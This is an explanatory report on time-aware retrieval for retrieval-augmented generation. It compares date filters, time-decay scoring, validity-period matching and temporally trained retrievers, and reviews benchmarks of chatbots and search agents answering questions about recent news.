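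The old labels would have been of little use for many of these questions because they pointed to documents that had moved or disappeared. For one question about an import error, the number of supporting documents rose from 12 to 26, and most of the new ones were outside LangChain's repository. The increase also lowers the highest possible Recall@10 from 0.83 to 0.38, however good the retriever.

Kuissi and colleagues ranked 14 retrievers by Recall@50 and found that, with new labels, only one pair changed places between the two years. The ranking was less stable when they measured how many key facts the top 20 results covered, with a Kendall's tau of 0.69.

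That result is reassuring for questions whose answers stay the same, but the study took its key facts from the original answers, so it tested whether later documents still supported those answers, not whether the answers were still the best ones. Kuissi and colleagues warn that on Wikipedia the answer may change, and suggest writing new key facts for each version of the collection. A 2024 test of the Larkhaven archive would list Oduya as the current mayor. If someone reused it today without changing the labels, a retriever would lose points for putting the 2025 passage first.

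Scores based only on dates do not need gold labels, but they can be circular. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether the top result is within two years of the target restates the rule of the two-year filter, so the filter passes almost automatically. A date score also ignores the subject. One analysis in *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic* counts any document from the right day as a success, which helps show how far off the misses were. This would be far too generous as a measure of success, because a football report from 2016 would pass for the question about that year's mayor.

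## Adding time to the ranking

A system can use dates in ranking in four ways. It can remove passages from the wrong period, lower a passage's score as it ages, compare the period in the question with the period for which a statement is true, or train the retriever to tell periods apart. The first two need only a few lines of code. All four improve results for some questions and worsen them for others, so the choice depends on what people ask.

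### Removing passages by date

A date filter can set an earliest date, a latest date or both. In *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, Grofsky (2025) uses a latest date for questions such as "What was true as of July 2022?" The system removes documents from after the date in the question and ranks the rest by similarity. In a test with three such questions, no later document got through. Grofsky points out that this confirms only that the code works, because the test reads the same date field as the filter.

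The program can filter passages by date before or after the similarity search. Suppose the retriever fetches 200 passages about Larkhaven's mayor and the program then removes those from before Vasko's term. About an eighth of the archive's mentions of the mayor date from that term, so roughly 25 remain. If the program filters first, all 200 candidates come from the right period.

A filter removes a passage that misses the range by a day, just as it removes one from another century. Suppose the system keeps only passages from the past two years when a question is about the present. The report of Vasko's oath is 641 days old, so the filter keeps it today. Starting in March 2027, the filter will remove it, even if Vasko is still mayor.

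A strict filter also discards every undated passage. If it checks only publication dates, it would exclude the 2021 sentence about Brandt's term when the question is about 2016.

Filters work best when each passage covers one clearly dated fact, which is why the two-year filter that Agarwal and colleagues tested did so well on short generated passages but made almost no difference on TimeQA.

### Lowering the score of old passages

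Time decay never removes a passage. It adds a bonus for being recent, and the bonus shrinks with age. Grofsky's version is

$$\text{score}=\alpha\cos(\vec q,\vec d)+(1-\alpha)\cdot 0.5^{\,\text{age}/h}$$

Here $h$ is the half-life, the number of days in which the bonus halves, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between similarity and age. Grofsky's default values are 0.7 for $\alpha$ and 14 days for $h$. These are the scores of three invented passages:

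| Passage | Cosine | Age in days | Similarity part | Age part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two days old | 0.78 | 2 | 0.546 | 0.272 | 0.82 |
| A month old | 0.82 | 30 | 0.574 | 0.068 | 0.64 |
| Five and a half years old | 0.85 | 2,000 | 0.595 | 0.000 | 0.60 |

This order suits someone who wants the latest news. But if the question is about an event five and a half years ago, the third passage is the right one, and it ranks last despite having the highest similarity. TempRALM has the same weakness.

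The age part can add at most 0.3, which equals the effect of a 0.43 difference in cosine similarity. Passages on the same subject often differ in similarity by only a few hundredths, so age decides the order among recent ones. The age part is practically zero after ten half-lives, or 140 days, so passages older than that are ranked against each other by similarity alone.

This happens with the resident's question, where the report of Vasko's oath had a cosine similarity of 0.79 and the 2021 passage naming Oduya had 0.86. With a half-life of 14 days, neither gets any bonus. They score 0.55 and 0.60, so the passage naming Oduya, the wrong mayor, still ranks first. With a half-life of three years, the oath report scores 0.75 and the 2021 passage 0.69, so the oath report ranks first.

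The half-life should match how quickly the fact changes. One that suits mayors would be far too long for weather forecasts. If mayors left office at a constant rate, and $h$ were the time in which half of all statements about who is mayor become outdated, then $0.5^{\text{age}/h}$ would be the probability that a statement of a given age was still true.

Grofsky's tests also show that the settings carry over poorly to different data. On 849,579 computer logon records, the default values never brought the newest relevant record into the top ten. With $\alpha$ at 0.3 and a half-life of 3 days, the formula succeeded on both test queries, but the records had almost identical text, so this was almost the same as sorting by date.

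A harder test used 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities published between June 2025 and March 2026. Grofsky ran five queries, such as "latest SQL injection vulnerabilities", and checked whether the newest relevant item reached the top ten:

| Ranking | Newest relevant item in the top ten | Precision@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0 of 5 | 0.84 |
| The 50 most similar items, newest first | 1 of 5 | 0.80 |
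| Time decay, $\alpha=0.7$ | 2 of 5 | 0.76 |
| Time decay, $\alpha=0.3$ | 3 of 5 | 0.68 |

Giving age more weight brought in more of the newest items but also more irrelevant ones. The test used only five queries, and Grofsky chose the best setting on the same five. The program also counted an item as relevant whenever it contained a phrase such as "sql injection", so the precision figures are rough.

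Decay could not make up for very low similarity. For the query about privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains more access rights than intended, the newest relevant item ranked 2,173rd by similarity alone and rose only to 104th with decay at $\alpha=0.3$.

### Measuring age from the question's date

A system can measure how far a passage's date is from the period in the question, instead of from today. *Chronofy* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on 897 questions about news. In each case, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered from the top five passages. Gold@5 measures how well the ranking brought the gold passages into those five.

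| What the ranking favoured | Gold@5 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0.341 | 45.0% |
| Recent passages | 0.200 | 38.1% |
| Passages close to the question's true date | 0.498 | 48.8% |
| Passages close to a date extracted from the question | 0.337 | 45.9% |

Favouring recent passages reduced the number of correct answers by about 62, while favouring passages close to the true date increased it by about 34. The true dates came from the test's labels, which a working system wouldn't have. A program that looked for the date in the question found one only 37.8% of the time. Using those dates added about eight correct answers, which could be chance, since Gold@5 didn't improve. In this test, extracting the date from the question was a bigger obstacle than choosing the ranking formula.

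Syed and colleagues also fitted separate decay rates to different kinds of fact. In a large database of world events, reports of fights and assaults lost their value faster than reports of diplomatic meetings. In the records of 100 hospital patients, the best rate was zero for diagnoses and highest for laboratory results. The best rate for vital signs was one-fiftieth of the rate for laboratory results, although the paper gives vital signs as its example of rapid decay. The fitted rates may therefore partly reflect the design of the test.

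### Matching the question to a validity period

Publication dates are only a stand-in for what the system needs to know, which is whether a statement was true at the time in question. TimelyRAG, the method that Nam and colleagues built for amended rules, compares the two periods directly. It first retrieves candidates by similarity. If the question is about time $q$ and a candidate's statement is valid from $s$ to $e$, the distance between them is

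$$\Delta=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s\le q\le e\\ \min(|q-s|,\,|q-e|) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

June 2016 falls within Brandt's term from 2012 to 2018, so a question about that month has a distance of zero to the sentence about the term, even though the passage appeared five years later. The question's distance to the report of Vasko's oath is almost nine years.

The program then adds three smaller terms. The first two measure the distance from the day the question was asked to the day the document entered the collection and to the validity period. The third measures the distance from the time in the question to the document's entry date. If a question or document has no usable event date, the program substitutes its entry date. It also excludes documents that entered the collection after the question was asked.

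Next, the program rescales the total distance so that the closest candidate gets 0 and the furthest gets about 1. If $z$ is the rescaled distance and $S$ the similarity, the final score is

$$\text{score}=(1-\alpha)\,S+\alpha\,e^{-\gamma z}$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how sharply the score falls with distance. Unlike Grofsky's $\alpha$, this one is the weight of time, and it changes from question to question:

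$$\alpha=\sigma(\gamma_1E+\gamma_2G)$$

$E$ is 1 if the question names a time and 0 if it doesn't. $G$ runs from 0 for a year to 3 for an hour, so a more precise date gives time more weight. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5. Because neither constant can be negative, the formula as printed always gives time at least half the weight.

The time score was inactive on FiQA, a set of finance questions unrelated to dates, so the results stayed exactly the same. But this test doesn't show what happens when someone asks a question unrelated to time in an archive full of dated passages.

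Nam and colleagues compared TimelyRAG with two filters on TimelyQABench, their set of questions about artificial rules. One filter removed documents whose validity periods, as far as fixed rules could tell, didn't fit the question. The other, which they call an oracle, used the correct dates from the test's labels. The scores are nDCG@5:

| Method | With BM25 | With BGE-M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0.209 | 0.178 |
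| Rule-based filter | 0.168 | 0.139 |
| TimelyRAG | 0.282 | 0.233 |
| Oracle filter | 0.332 | 0.277 |

Filtering by rules worked worse than ignoring dates, and filtering with the correct dates (the oracle) worked best. Both filters remove documents, so the gap between them comes from the quality of the time information. A wrong date does less harm in TimelyRAG because it only lowers a document's score. TimelyRAG achieved more than half of the oracle's improvement and added only 2 to 3 milliseconds per question.

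The size of the improvement is less certain. With BM25, it averages 35% in this comparison, which scores five results, but the paper reports a largest improvement of 28.6% in any of the four subject areas when ten are scored. When GPT-5 compared answers based on the two rankings, it chose those based on TimelyRAG in 56% to 66% of cases and the others in 13% to 15%.

TimelyRAG made retrieval worse for questions about what a company policy was in the past. With BM25, nDCG@10 for these questions fell from 0.186 to 0.157. Nam and colleagues conclude that such questions need more precise handling of past validity periods. One possible cause is the term that measures how long before the question a document entered the collection. Like time decay, it penalises old documents, which are often the right ones for these questions.

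This method is hard to use on news mainly because articles seldom give the end of a validity period. Without an end date, the 2014 statement about Brandt would count as valid today, just like the report about Vasko. Rules are easier to handle because a new version usually ends the previous one. In a news archive, a program would have to link all the statements about the same office and set the end of each mayor's term to the start of the next.

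### Scoring the subject and the time separately

A retriever can pick passages just because they contain the year in the question. Zhang and colleagues built MRAG to avoid this. A language model first splits the question into its subject and its time condition. For example, "Who won the latest America's Next Top Model as of 2021?" becomes a question about winners of the programme, plus the condition that the season is the last one before the end of 2021.

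MRAG then searches using the subject alone. It reduces 1,000 passages to 100 by checking for keywords and reorders those 100 with the Gemma reranker. It splits the passages into sentences, because a passage may contain several dates unrelated to the question. Splitting can separate a winner's name from the date of the win, so a language model also condenses each of the top five passages into one sentence.

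MRAG gives each sentence a similarity score and a time score. The time score comes from one of six fixed curves, one for each combination of "first" or "last" with "before", "after" or "between". For a question about the last event before 1981, a sentence about 1970 gets a time score of about 0.9. MRAG multiplies the two scores and ranks the passages by their best sentences.

Grofsky's formula adds the age score to the similarity score, so a passage with an age score of zero can still rank highly if it is similar enough to the question. MRAG multiplies by the time score, so a time score of zero makes the product zero. This has almost the same effect as filtering out passages with badly wrong dates.

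The test set, TempRAGEval, has 1,000 questions, half of them from TimeQA and half from SituatedQA. Annotators rewrote the time conditions of 757. These are the results for the rewritten questions:

| Source of the questions | Marked passage ranked first: Gemma | MRAG | Marked passage in the top five: Gemma | MRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA | 26.0% | 37.1% | 66.6% | 74.3% |
| SituatedQA | 20.3% | 31.1% | 45.3% | 59.2% |

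Retrieving better passages also improved the answers. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, exact match rose from 44.0% to 49.2% on the TimeQA half and from 60.0% to 65.8% on the SituatedQA half. The gains were smaller with the 70-billion-parameter version, at 3.6 points on TimeQA and 2.2 on SituatedQA.

The extra steps make MRAG slower. It needed 2.33 seconds per question on one graphics processor, compared with 1.03 seconds for Gemma alone and 0.14 for the small reranker MiniLM. Summaries can also introduce errors. One summary of a passage about a playoff series that the Anaheim Ducks won in 2009 wrongly stated that they won the Stanley Cup that year. They won it in 2007. MRAG gives the reader model the original passages, so a bad summary affects only the ranking. Leaving out the summaries would avoid such errors, but the share of questions with a marked passage in first place would fall by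 about four or five percentage points.

Q-TIE also keeps time and meaning separate. Its difficulty with questions about several events shows that a separate time score helps only if the system can identify which time the question refers to. TempRAGEval mostly avoids this problem because its questions include explicit time conditions. It also leaves out events after the models' training cutoffs, so MRAG's results provide little evidence about present-anchored questions.

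### Training the retriever on time

The methods so far adjust scores that an ordinary retriever has already produced. Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025), in *TempRetriever*, instead put the date into the embedding. One network encodes the text as 768 numbers and another encodes the date as 768 more, and the program joins the two lists. The same happens with the question and the date it mentions. The dot product of two joined lists is the sum of the dot products of their parts:

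$$[\vec q_{\text{text}};\vec q_{\text{date}}]\cdot[\vec d_{\text{text}};\vec d_{\text{date}}]=\vec q_{\text{text}}\cdot\vec d_{\text{text}}+\vec q_{\text{date}}\cdot\vec d_{\text{date}}$$

As in time decay, the score is a similarity part plus a time part. Here the model learns the time part from examples, so it can allow for articles published some time after an event. The program can also compute the passage embeddings in advance, so dates influence the first search as well as the reordering.

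The researchers tested it on two newspaper archives. One consists of 19.9 million passages from the *New York Times*, with questions about 1987 to 2007. The other has about 151,000 passages from American newspapers of 1800 to 1920. The figures are the share of questions for which the top passage contained the answer text:

| Method | *New York Times* | Papers of 1800–1920 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 63.0% | 45.7% |
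| Date added as plain text | 63.4% | 45.8% |
| Date added between special markers | 58.4% | 45.8% |
| TempRetriever | 69.8% | 50.1% |

Simply writing the date into the text made almost no difference, even though the researchers trained the model on text in that form. TempRetriever's advantage shrank as more passages were counted. For the *New York Times*, the share of questions with the answer in the top 100 passages rose only from 96.2% to 97.8%. Answers also improved only slightly, with exact match rising from 38.2% to 39.3% when Llama 3 8B answered from the top passage alone. Some of the extra passages may have contained the right name without supporting the answer.

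Abdallah and colleagues also varied how they chose the wrong passages used in training. On both archives, choosing passages from a different year gave better rankings than choosing them at random. This supports the idea that ordinary retrievers handle time badly because their training seldom requires them to handle it.

TempRetriever depends heavily on the date in the question. For questions without one, it uses a model trained to predict the year. That model was right 20% of the time and off by 3.5 years on average. On 1,000 test questions without dates, the version of TempRetriever that did best in validation ranked a passage containing the answer first for 41.7%, compared with 41.9% for ordinary embeddings.

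TMRL, the method in *Efficient Temporal-aware Matryoshka Adaptation for Temporal Information Retrieval*, uses less space. It builds on nested embeddings, which still work for search when cut to their first 64 or 256 numbers. TMRL reserves the first 64 to 128 numbers for time. During training, the model condenses its representations of the date words into this part and learns to place a passage close to the right question and far from questions about other times.

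The paper compares four retrievers trained to handle time, all based on Contriever, on questions about Nobel Prize winners. TS-Retriever learns from questions with altered time expressions, and TSM trains seven models and averages their parameters.

| Method | nDCG@10 | Storage | Time to index 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Retriever | 53.6 | 0.8 GiB | Under 1 second |
| TempRetriever | 63.0 | 1.6 GiB | 82 seconds |
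| TSM | 64.6 | 5.7 GiB | Under 1 second |
| TMRL | 68.4 | 0.8 GiB | Under 1 second |

TempRetriever takes so long because it runs the temporal tagger SUTime on every document. The researchers also couldn't train it reliably on the other five embedding models they tried.

All four methods greatly improved Contriever, which scored 21.5 without any of this training. But TMRL's section for time accounts for little of its improvement, since nested embeddings trained on the same questions without that section reached 66.3. The section made a larger difference on TimeQA, where it raised the score from 42.0 to 49.0.

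The choice of model can matter even more. The general-purpose embedding model gte scored 80.5 on the Nobel questions without time-specific training, 12 points above Contriever with TMRL, so it is worth testing a newer retriever before training one.

The paper also reports where TMRL does badly. On TimeQA, its embeddings beat ordinary nested ones only with 256 numbers or more, and cutting them to 64 reduced the score from 49.0 to 26.9. With full-length embeddings from gte and another model, bge, TMRL found slightly fewer relevant passages in the top 100. Training on time also made Contriever worse on ordinary questions, and its nDCG@10 on Natural Questions fell from 25.4 to about 18.

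TMRL's training data are another limitation. To give the model clear examples, the researchers discarded every sentence with more than one time expression. That rule might exclude a sentence such as "held the office from 2012 to 2018", which is the kind of evidence that historical questions need. The researchers also didn't test TMRL on large collections of news, laws or policies.

Shortening the embeddings can still make search faster. With 256 numbers per embedding, the TimeQA index took up a third of the space, and the score was 92% of what the full embeddings achieved. Another method used the first 64 numbers to select 100 candidates, then reordered them using the full embeddings. This cut the search time from 0.69 to 0.25 seconds on a collection enlarged to 1.1 million passages. On the original collection, the score fell from 49.0 to 46.4.

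### Language models that prefer new dates

In the comparison on TimelyQABench, GPT-4o-mini was given the dates and reordered the passages. It scored 0.195, below BM25 alone.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, found one possible reason. They had seven language models rank the top 100 passages for each of 129 search queries. They then added a false publication date to every passage. The passage in last place got 1 January 2025, and each place above it got a date one year earlier, back to 1926 for first place. The models then ranked the passages again.

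Passages with newer dates moved up the ranking with every model, raising the average year of the top ten by 0.8 to 4.8 years. Each place in the list corresponded to one year, so passages in the new top ten had previously ranked up to 4.8 places lower on average. A few passages moved much further, in one case by 95 places. Llama 3 8B was the most affected, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B were among the least.

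These figures probably overstate the preference. The original top ten had the ten oldest dates, so any change in the order, even a random one, would have made the new top ten look more recent. The experiment didn't include a second ranking without dates to measure how much the order changes without them.

A second test avoids much of this problem. The researchers took pairs of passages that people had judged equally relevant and asked four open models to choose between them. They then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again with the passages in the same order. This reversed up to 25% of the choices on average.

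Fang and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently. A preference for newer dates could help with questions about the present, but it does harm when the question is about 2016. It also gives an advantage to publishers who change the date on a page without changing its text. Anyone who uses a language model as a reranker can test for this preference by swapping the dates on a few passages and checking whether the order changes.

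### Which method for which question

No single method suits every question, so a system that receives several kinds has to choose after reading the question:

| Question | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| What is the latest news about the harbour? | Time decay with a half-life of days or weeks | Recent but less relevant passages move up |
| Who is the mayor? | Time decay with a half-life of years, or validity periods if the records include end dates | A statement without an end date looks current |
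| Who was the mayor in 2016? | Validity periods, or decay measured from 2016 | Decay measured from today puts the right passage last |
| What had the council announced by May 2014? | A filter with a latest date | Pages may have changed since their stated date |
| Which refund rule applied in June 2024? | Validity periods | The program extracts the wrong dates from the rule |
| What is the chemical formula of water? | Similarity only | A time score would only disturb the ranking |

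If the dates are unreliable, lowering a passage's score is safer than removing the passage. If a system can't tell which period a question means, ranking by similarity alone is safer than assuming it means the present. Syed and colleagues found that favouring recent passages lost more correct answers than the best use of dates gained.

Most of these methods only reorder passages that the retriever has already found. The newest relevant item was among the 50 most similar for only one of Grofsky's five queries about vulnerabilities, so reordering those 50 could have succeeded for at most one query. The better results came from applying decay to all 4,500 items. This is slower for millions of passages, and Grofsky suggests dividing the index by period instead.

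Fetching more candidates is the simplest remedy, but it helps only up to a point. When Nam and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 10 to 50, TimelyRAG's score with BM25 rose from 0.265 to 0.282. Increasing it from 50 to 250 made no difference.

A system could also run two searches, one limited to the question's period and one with no date limit, and merge the results with reciprocal rank fusion. The first would find passages from the right years that similarity alone ranks too low. The second would keep undated passages and later accounts, such as the 2021 sentence about Brandt's term.

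## Searching the live web for recent facts

An operator can add time to a ranking only if it controls the collection and can store dates, change the scoring formula and fetch more candidates. On the live web, a search company decides which pages to collect and how to rank them. The system gets a short list of results, often through a search agent, which is a language model that runs its own web searches and opens pages before it answers.

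### From an event to a search result

Suppose Irene Vasko resigned as mayor of Larkhaven at nine o'clock this morning. The news has to pass through several steps before a chatbot can report it, and it can get lost at any of them:

| Step | What happens | How the resignation can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The local paper puts a story online | The paper hasn't written it yet, and nobody else covers the town |
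| Crawling | A search company's crawler saves the page | The crawler hasn't returned to the site, or the paper blocks it |
| Indexing | The company adds the text to its searchable index | It leaves the page out or records the wrong date |
| Ranking | The engine orders the pages that match a query | Older pages that call Vasko the mayor come first |
| Snippets | The engine shows a short extract from each page | The extract contains Vasko's name but not the resignation |
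| Caching | A system reuses the results of an earlier search | The stored results date from before nine o'clock |

A crawler may reach a new page in just over an hour, which was the typical wait for Common Crawl in *ReGKG-2025*. A search engine's own crawler may be slower, especially for a small newspaper.

Some publishers try to keep crawlers out by listing them in a file called robots.txt, which a crawler is supposed to read first but can ignore. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) reports a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism that included both publishers that block crawlers and publishers that allow them. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search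 returned the original article in the first three results.

The tools often gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer. They also invented links and cited copies of articles on other sites, and several seemed to ignore robots.txt. These tools date from early 2025, so their error rates probably don't apply to current ones. Copies are still a problem for questions about time, because a copied article may have a later date than the original or no date at all.

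A page in the index can also block a program that tries to open it. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) ran web searches for 8,072 questions in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, a study of when stored search results go out of date. They tried to fetch the top results but got no page at all for about 16% of the questions. The pages that change fastest, such as live scoreboards, were among those that blocked the program.

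The story about the resignation also has to outrank 21 months of pages that call Vasko the mayor, some of which have had time to collect links. A search for "Vasko resigns" would probably find the story, but an agent would send that query only if it already had some hint of a resignation.

### Reusing stored results

Many systems store search results in a cache and reuse them, because searching is slow and costs money. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the delivery company DoorDash. When the system answered the same 500 questions a second time, it took 99.4% of its results from the cache, and its average response time fell from 4.6 to 1.5 seconds. Each stored result has an expiry time, which is shorter for subjects that change quickly.

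Choosing the expiry time is the same problem as choosing a half-life for time decay. Mansoor and colleagues fetched the same pages again after 1, 12 and 24 hours and after seven days, and used the changes to estimate half-lives for several classes of question. Their formula for the probability that a stored item is out of date at age $\Delta t$ reduces to

$$P=1-2^{-m\,\Delta t/h}$$

Here $h$ is the half-life and $m$ depends on what the system has stored: 1.5 for a finished answer, 1.2 for a list of web addresses and 1 for the text of a page. The system reuses a finished answer only while $P$ is at most 10%. These are the resulting time limits:

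| Class of question | Half-life | Longest reuse of a finished answer |
|---|---|---|
| Company and policy facts | 16 days | 39 hours |
| News and finance | 15 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 18 minutes |

A mayor's name would probably fall into the slowest of these classes. If the system stored "Irene Vasko" at eight this morning, an hour before she resigned, it could repeat that answer until almost eleven tomorrow night.

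In a simulation with day-old results, this method avoided 98% of searches, and 3.3% of the reused items were based on a page that had changed. A simpler cache with a fixed expiry time for each class avoided 72% of searches and had an error rate of 14.9%. These rates overstate the harm from changed pages, because a small language model classified only about a third of the changes as making the stored answer wrong.

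However, they leave out new pages. Mansoor and colleagues counted a stored result as out of date only if one of its own pages had changed. The report of Vasko's resignation would be a new page, and last month's articles would not change, so the stored result would still count as fresh.

### Six chatbots and same-day news

The first regular test of whether systems could find recent facts used news quizzes. RealTime QA began in 2022 and released about ten questions a week, mostly multiple-choice questions from sites such as CNN. The best systems with search scored roughly 60% at first and just over 80% by 2024. The test no longer distinguishes between good systems, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RealTime QA*, an entry in a database of AI tests.

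A larger test followed in February 2026. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected the top 15 articles every day for 14 days from each of six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote 25 questions a day from each service's articles, in that service's language, for a total of 2,100 questions.

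Each question asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or a quotation, and offered five answers. The wrong ones were plausible, for example a number close to the right one. Every question also gave the current date. The researchers put the questions to six chatbots in parallel, with each company's own web search switched on:

| Model | All services | US & Canada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
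| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

All six models had training cutoffs at least a year before the test, so the scores show that search engines had indexed reports of most of these stories within about a day.

Multiple choice makes the task easier, because a model can rule out answers without finding the article. Without search, the five newer models answered 51–61% of the US & Canada questions correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing. Search raised their accuracy by between 31 percentage points (GPT-5) and 46 percentage points (Grok 4).

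Suzgun and colleagues ran one more day's questions, from 6 April 2026, with and without the answer options to see how much the options helped. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 70–71% without. The drop ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. Three language models graded the free answers, and all three agreed on 94.7% of them. No person checked the grades, and one day is a small sample. But people usually ask chatbots questions without a list of answers, so the lower figures are more realistic.

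People also ask questions that contain mistakes. For four days the researchers made one detail false in questions from the US & Canada service and added a sixth answer option for rejecting the question. Grok 4 answered 70% of these questions correctly and GPT-5 only 19%, which is close to chance. When a question stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84, GPT-5 gave a birth name and didn't mention that it was his father who had died. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spotted 78% of the false details but answered only 46% of the questions correctly.

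Someone whose knowledge is out of date can easily make this kind of mistake, for example by asking what Mayor Oduya said yesterday when Oduya is no longer mayor. The study didn't report results for outdated details separately.

### Missing pages and near misses

The six chatbots made 1,497 errors in the main test. Three language models sorted each error into one of eight types, and the most common label decided each case. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had found a source on the right subject but with different details. The chatbot had found the right source and misread it in only 3.3% of the errors.

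This makes retrieval the main weakness, but search engines may not be the only cause, because the language model writes the queries and chooses which results to rely on. The labels are also approximate. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, and the paper names two different sets of models as the judges.

The judges labelled only 1.8% of the errors as confusion about time. Suzgun and colleagues consider this too low, because many such mistakes were counted in the category for sources with different details. For example, one question asked when a Turkish governor had attended a memorial ceremony that later led to criminal complaints. The BBC gave the date as 4 February 2021. GPT-5 reported 4 February 2023, citing another news site, and chose the option closest to that date. A date with the right day and month but the wrong year is the kind of near match that scored unusually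 high in *MRAG*'s tests of retrievers.

Figures that grow as an event unfolds cause similar errors. One question from 17 February was how many residents the authorities had evacuated from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir because of floods in late January. The BBC reported about 180,000. GPT-5 found articles that gave 50,000, probably because they were published earlier in the floods.

Some of the errors are debatable. For example, the BBC wrote that the television series *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers. Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from the figures for each season and chose five million, which the researchers counted as wrong.

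### Hindi and local news

The six models averaged 79.3% accuracy for Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five services. Every model did worst in Hindi. The models wrote fluent Hindi, so Suzgun and colleagues attribute most of the gap to retrieval.

The chatbots' citations support this. For the Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site. When a question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, GPT-5 answered ten percent, a figure typical of English-language shipping sites, while the BBC Hindi article gave seven percent.

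Poor search coverage of Hindi is only one possible cause. The researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in India would see. BBC Hindi also published more local, transport and education stories than the other services, and chatbots did worse on those subjects in every language. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the researchers compared questions on the same subject.

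Local stories are a problem in languages other than Hindi too. Searches were especially likely to find nothing relevant for questions about small places, minor officials and the details of regional events. A question about Larkhaven's mayor is this kind of question.

### Why BBC news is a favourable case

The BBC's pages are prominent in search engines and many other outlets cover the same events, so a chatbot can get the answer without opening the BBC's article. This matters because the BBC uses robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies that copy its pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cited the BBC and GPT-5 cited it in only 0.2% of its answers, yet they scored 90.4% and 85.0% respectively. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, perhaps because its crawler follows these restrictions less strictly.

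If the Larkhaven paper blocked the same crawlers, a chatbot might have no other report of Vasko's resignation to find. The test questions were also unusually clear. They gave the date, named the people and asked for a single fact, whereas the resident just asks who the mayor is.

### LiveNewsBench

The BBC study compared finished products, so it can't separate the effect of the language model from that of the search engine behind it. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) gave many models the same search tool. They took major events from Wikipedia's archive of current events and collected an average of 5.3 news articles about each. GPT-5.1 then wrote questions that required information from more than one article. A person checked the questions until 200 had passed, all about events from November and December 2025.

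At each step, a model could send search queries, open pages from the results or give its answer. A query returned ten results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet. The standard limit was five queries and five pages per question. These are the results for some of the 13 models:

| Model | Queries per question | Pages opened per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 3.3 | 2.6 | 84.5% |
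| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 | 0.6 | 60.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.6 | 0.1 | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.9 | 1.1 | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.7 | 1.6 | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9 | 0.3 | 11.0% |

Some of the low scores reflect errors in using the tools more than difficulty finding news. Kimi K2 Thinking failed to use the tools in the right format for 44% of the questions, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

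Every model searched more often than it opened a page, so the models relied heavily on snippets. Qwen3 8B answered almost half of the questions correctly while opening about one page for every ten questions. The two versions of DeepSeek V3.2 opened the most pages and had the highest scores with this tool. But GPT-OSS-120B opened more pages than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scored far lower. The study didn't test what happens when a model has to open the pages.

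Snippets are riskier for questions about the present than these results suggest. A snippet may omit the sentence that dates the facts, and many search results come without a publication date. If a snippet reads "Irene Vasko, mayor of Larkhaven, opened the autumn fair", its October date may appear only on the full page.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the maximum number of queries while keeping the limit of five pages:

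| Model | 1 query | 3 queries | 5 queries | 7 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 (no thinking) | 20.0% | 79.0% | 83.0% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.5% | 79.0% | 82.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.5% | 72.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.5% | 69.0% | 72.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.5% | 70.0% | 60.5% | 74.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7.5% | 47.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% |

All six models scored higher when allowed seven search queries instead of one, with gains of 4 to 64.5 points. The largest gains are partly an artefact, because open models such as Kimi K2 Thinking often ignored the one-query limit and the program counted their badly formatted output as a failure. GPT-5.2 gained only 12 points, 10 of them between one and three queries.

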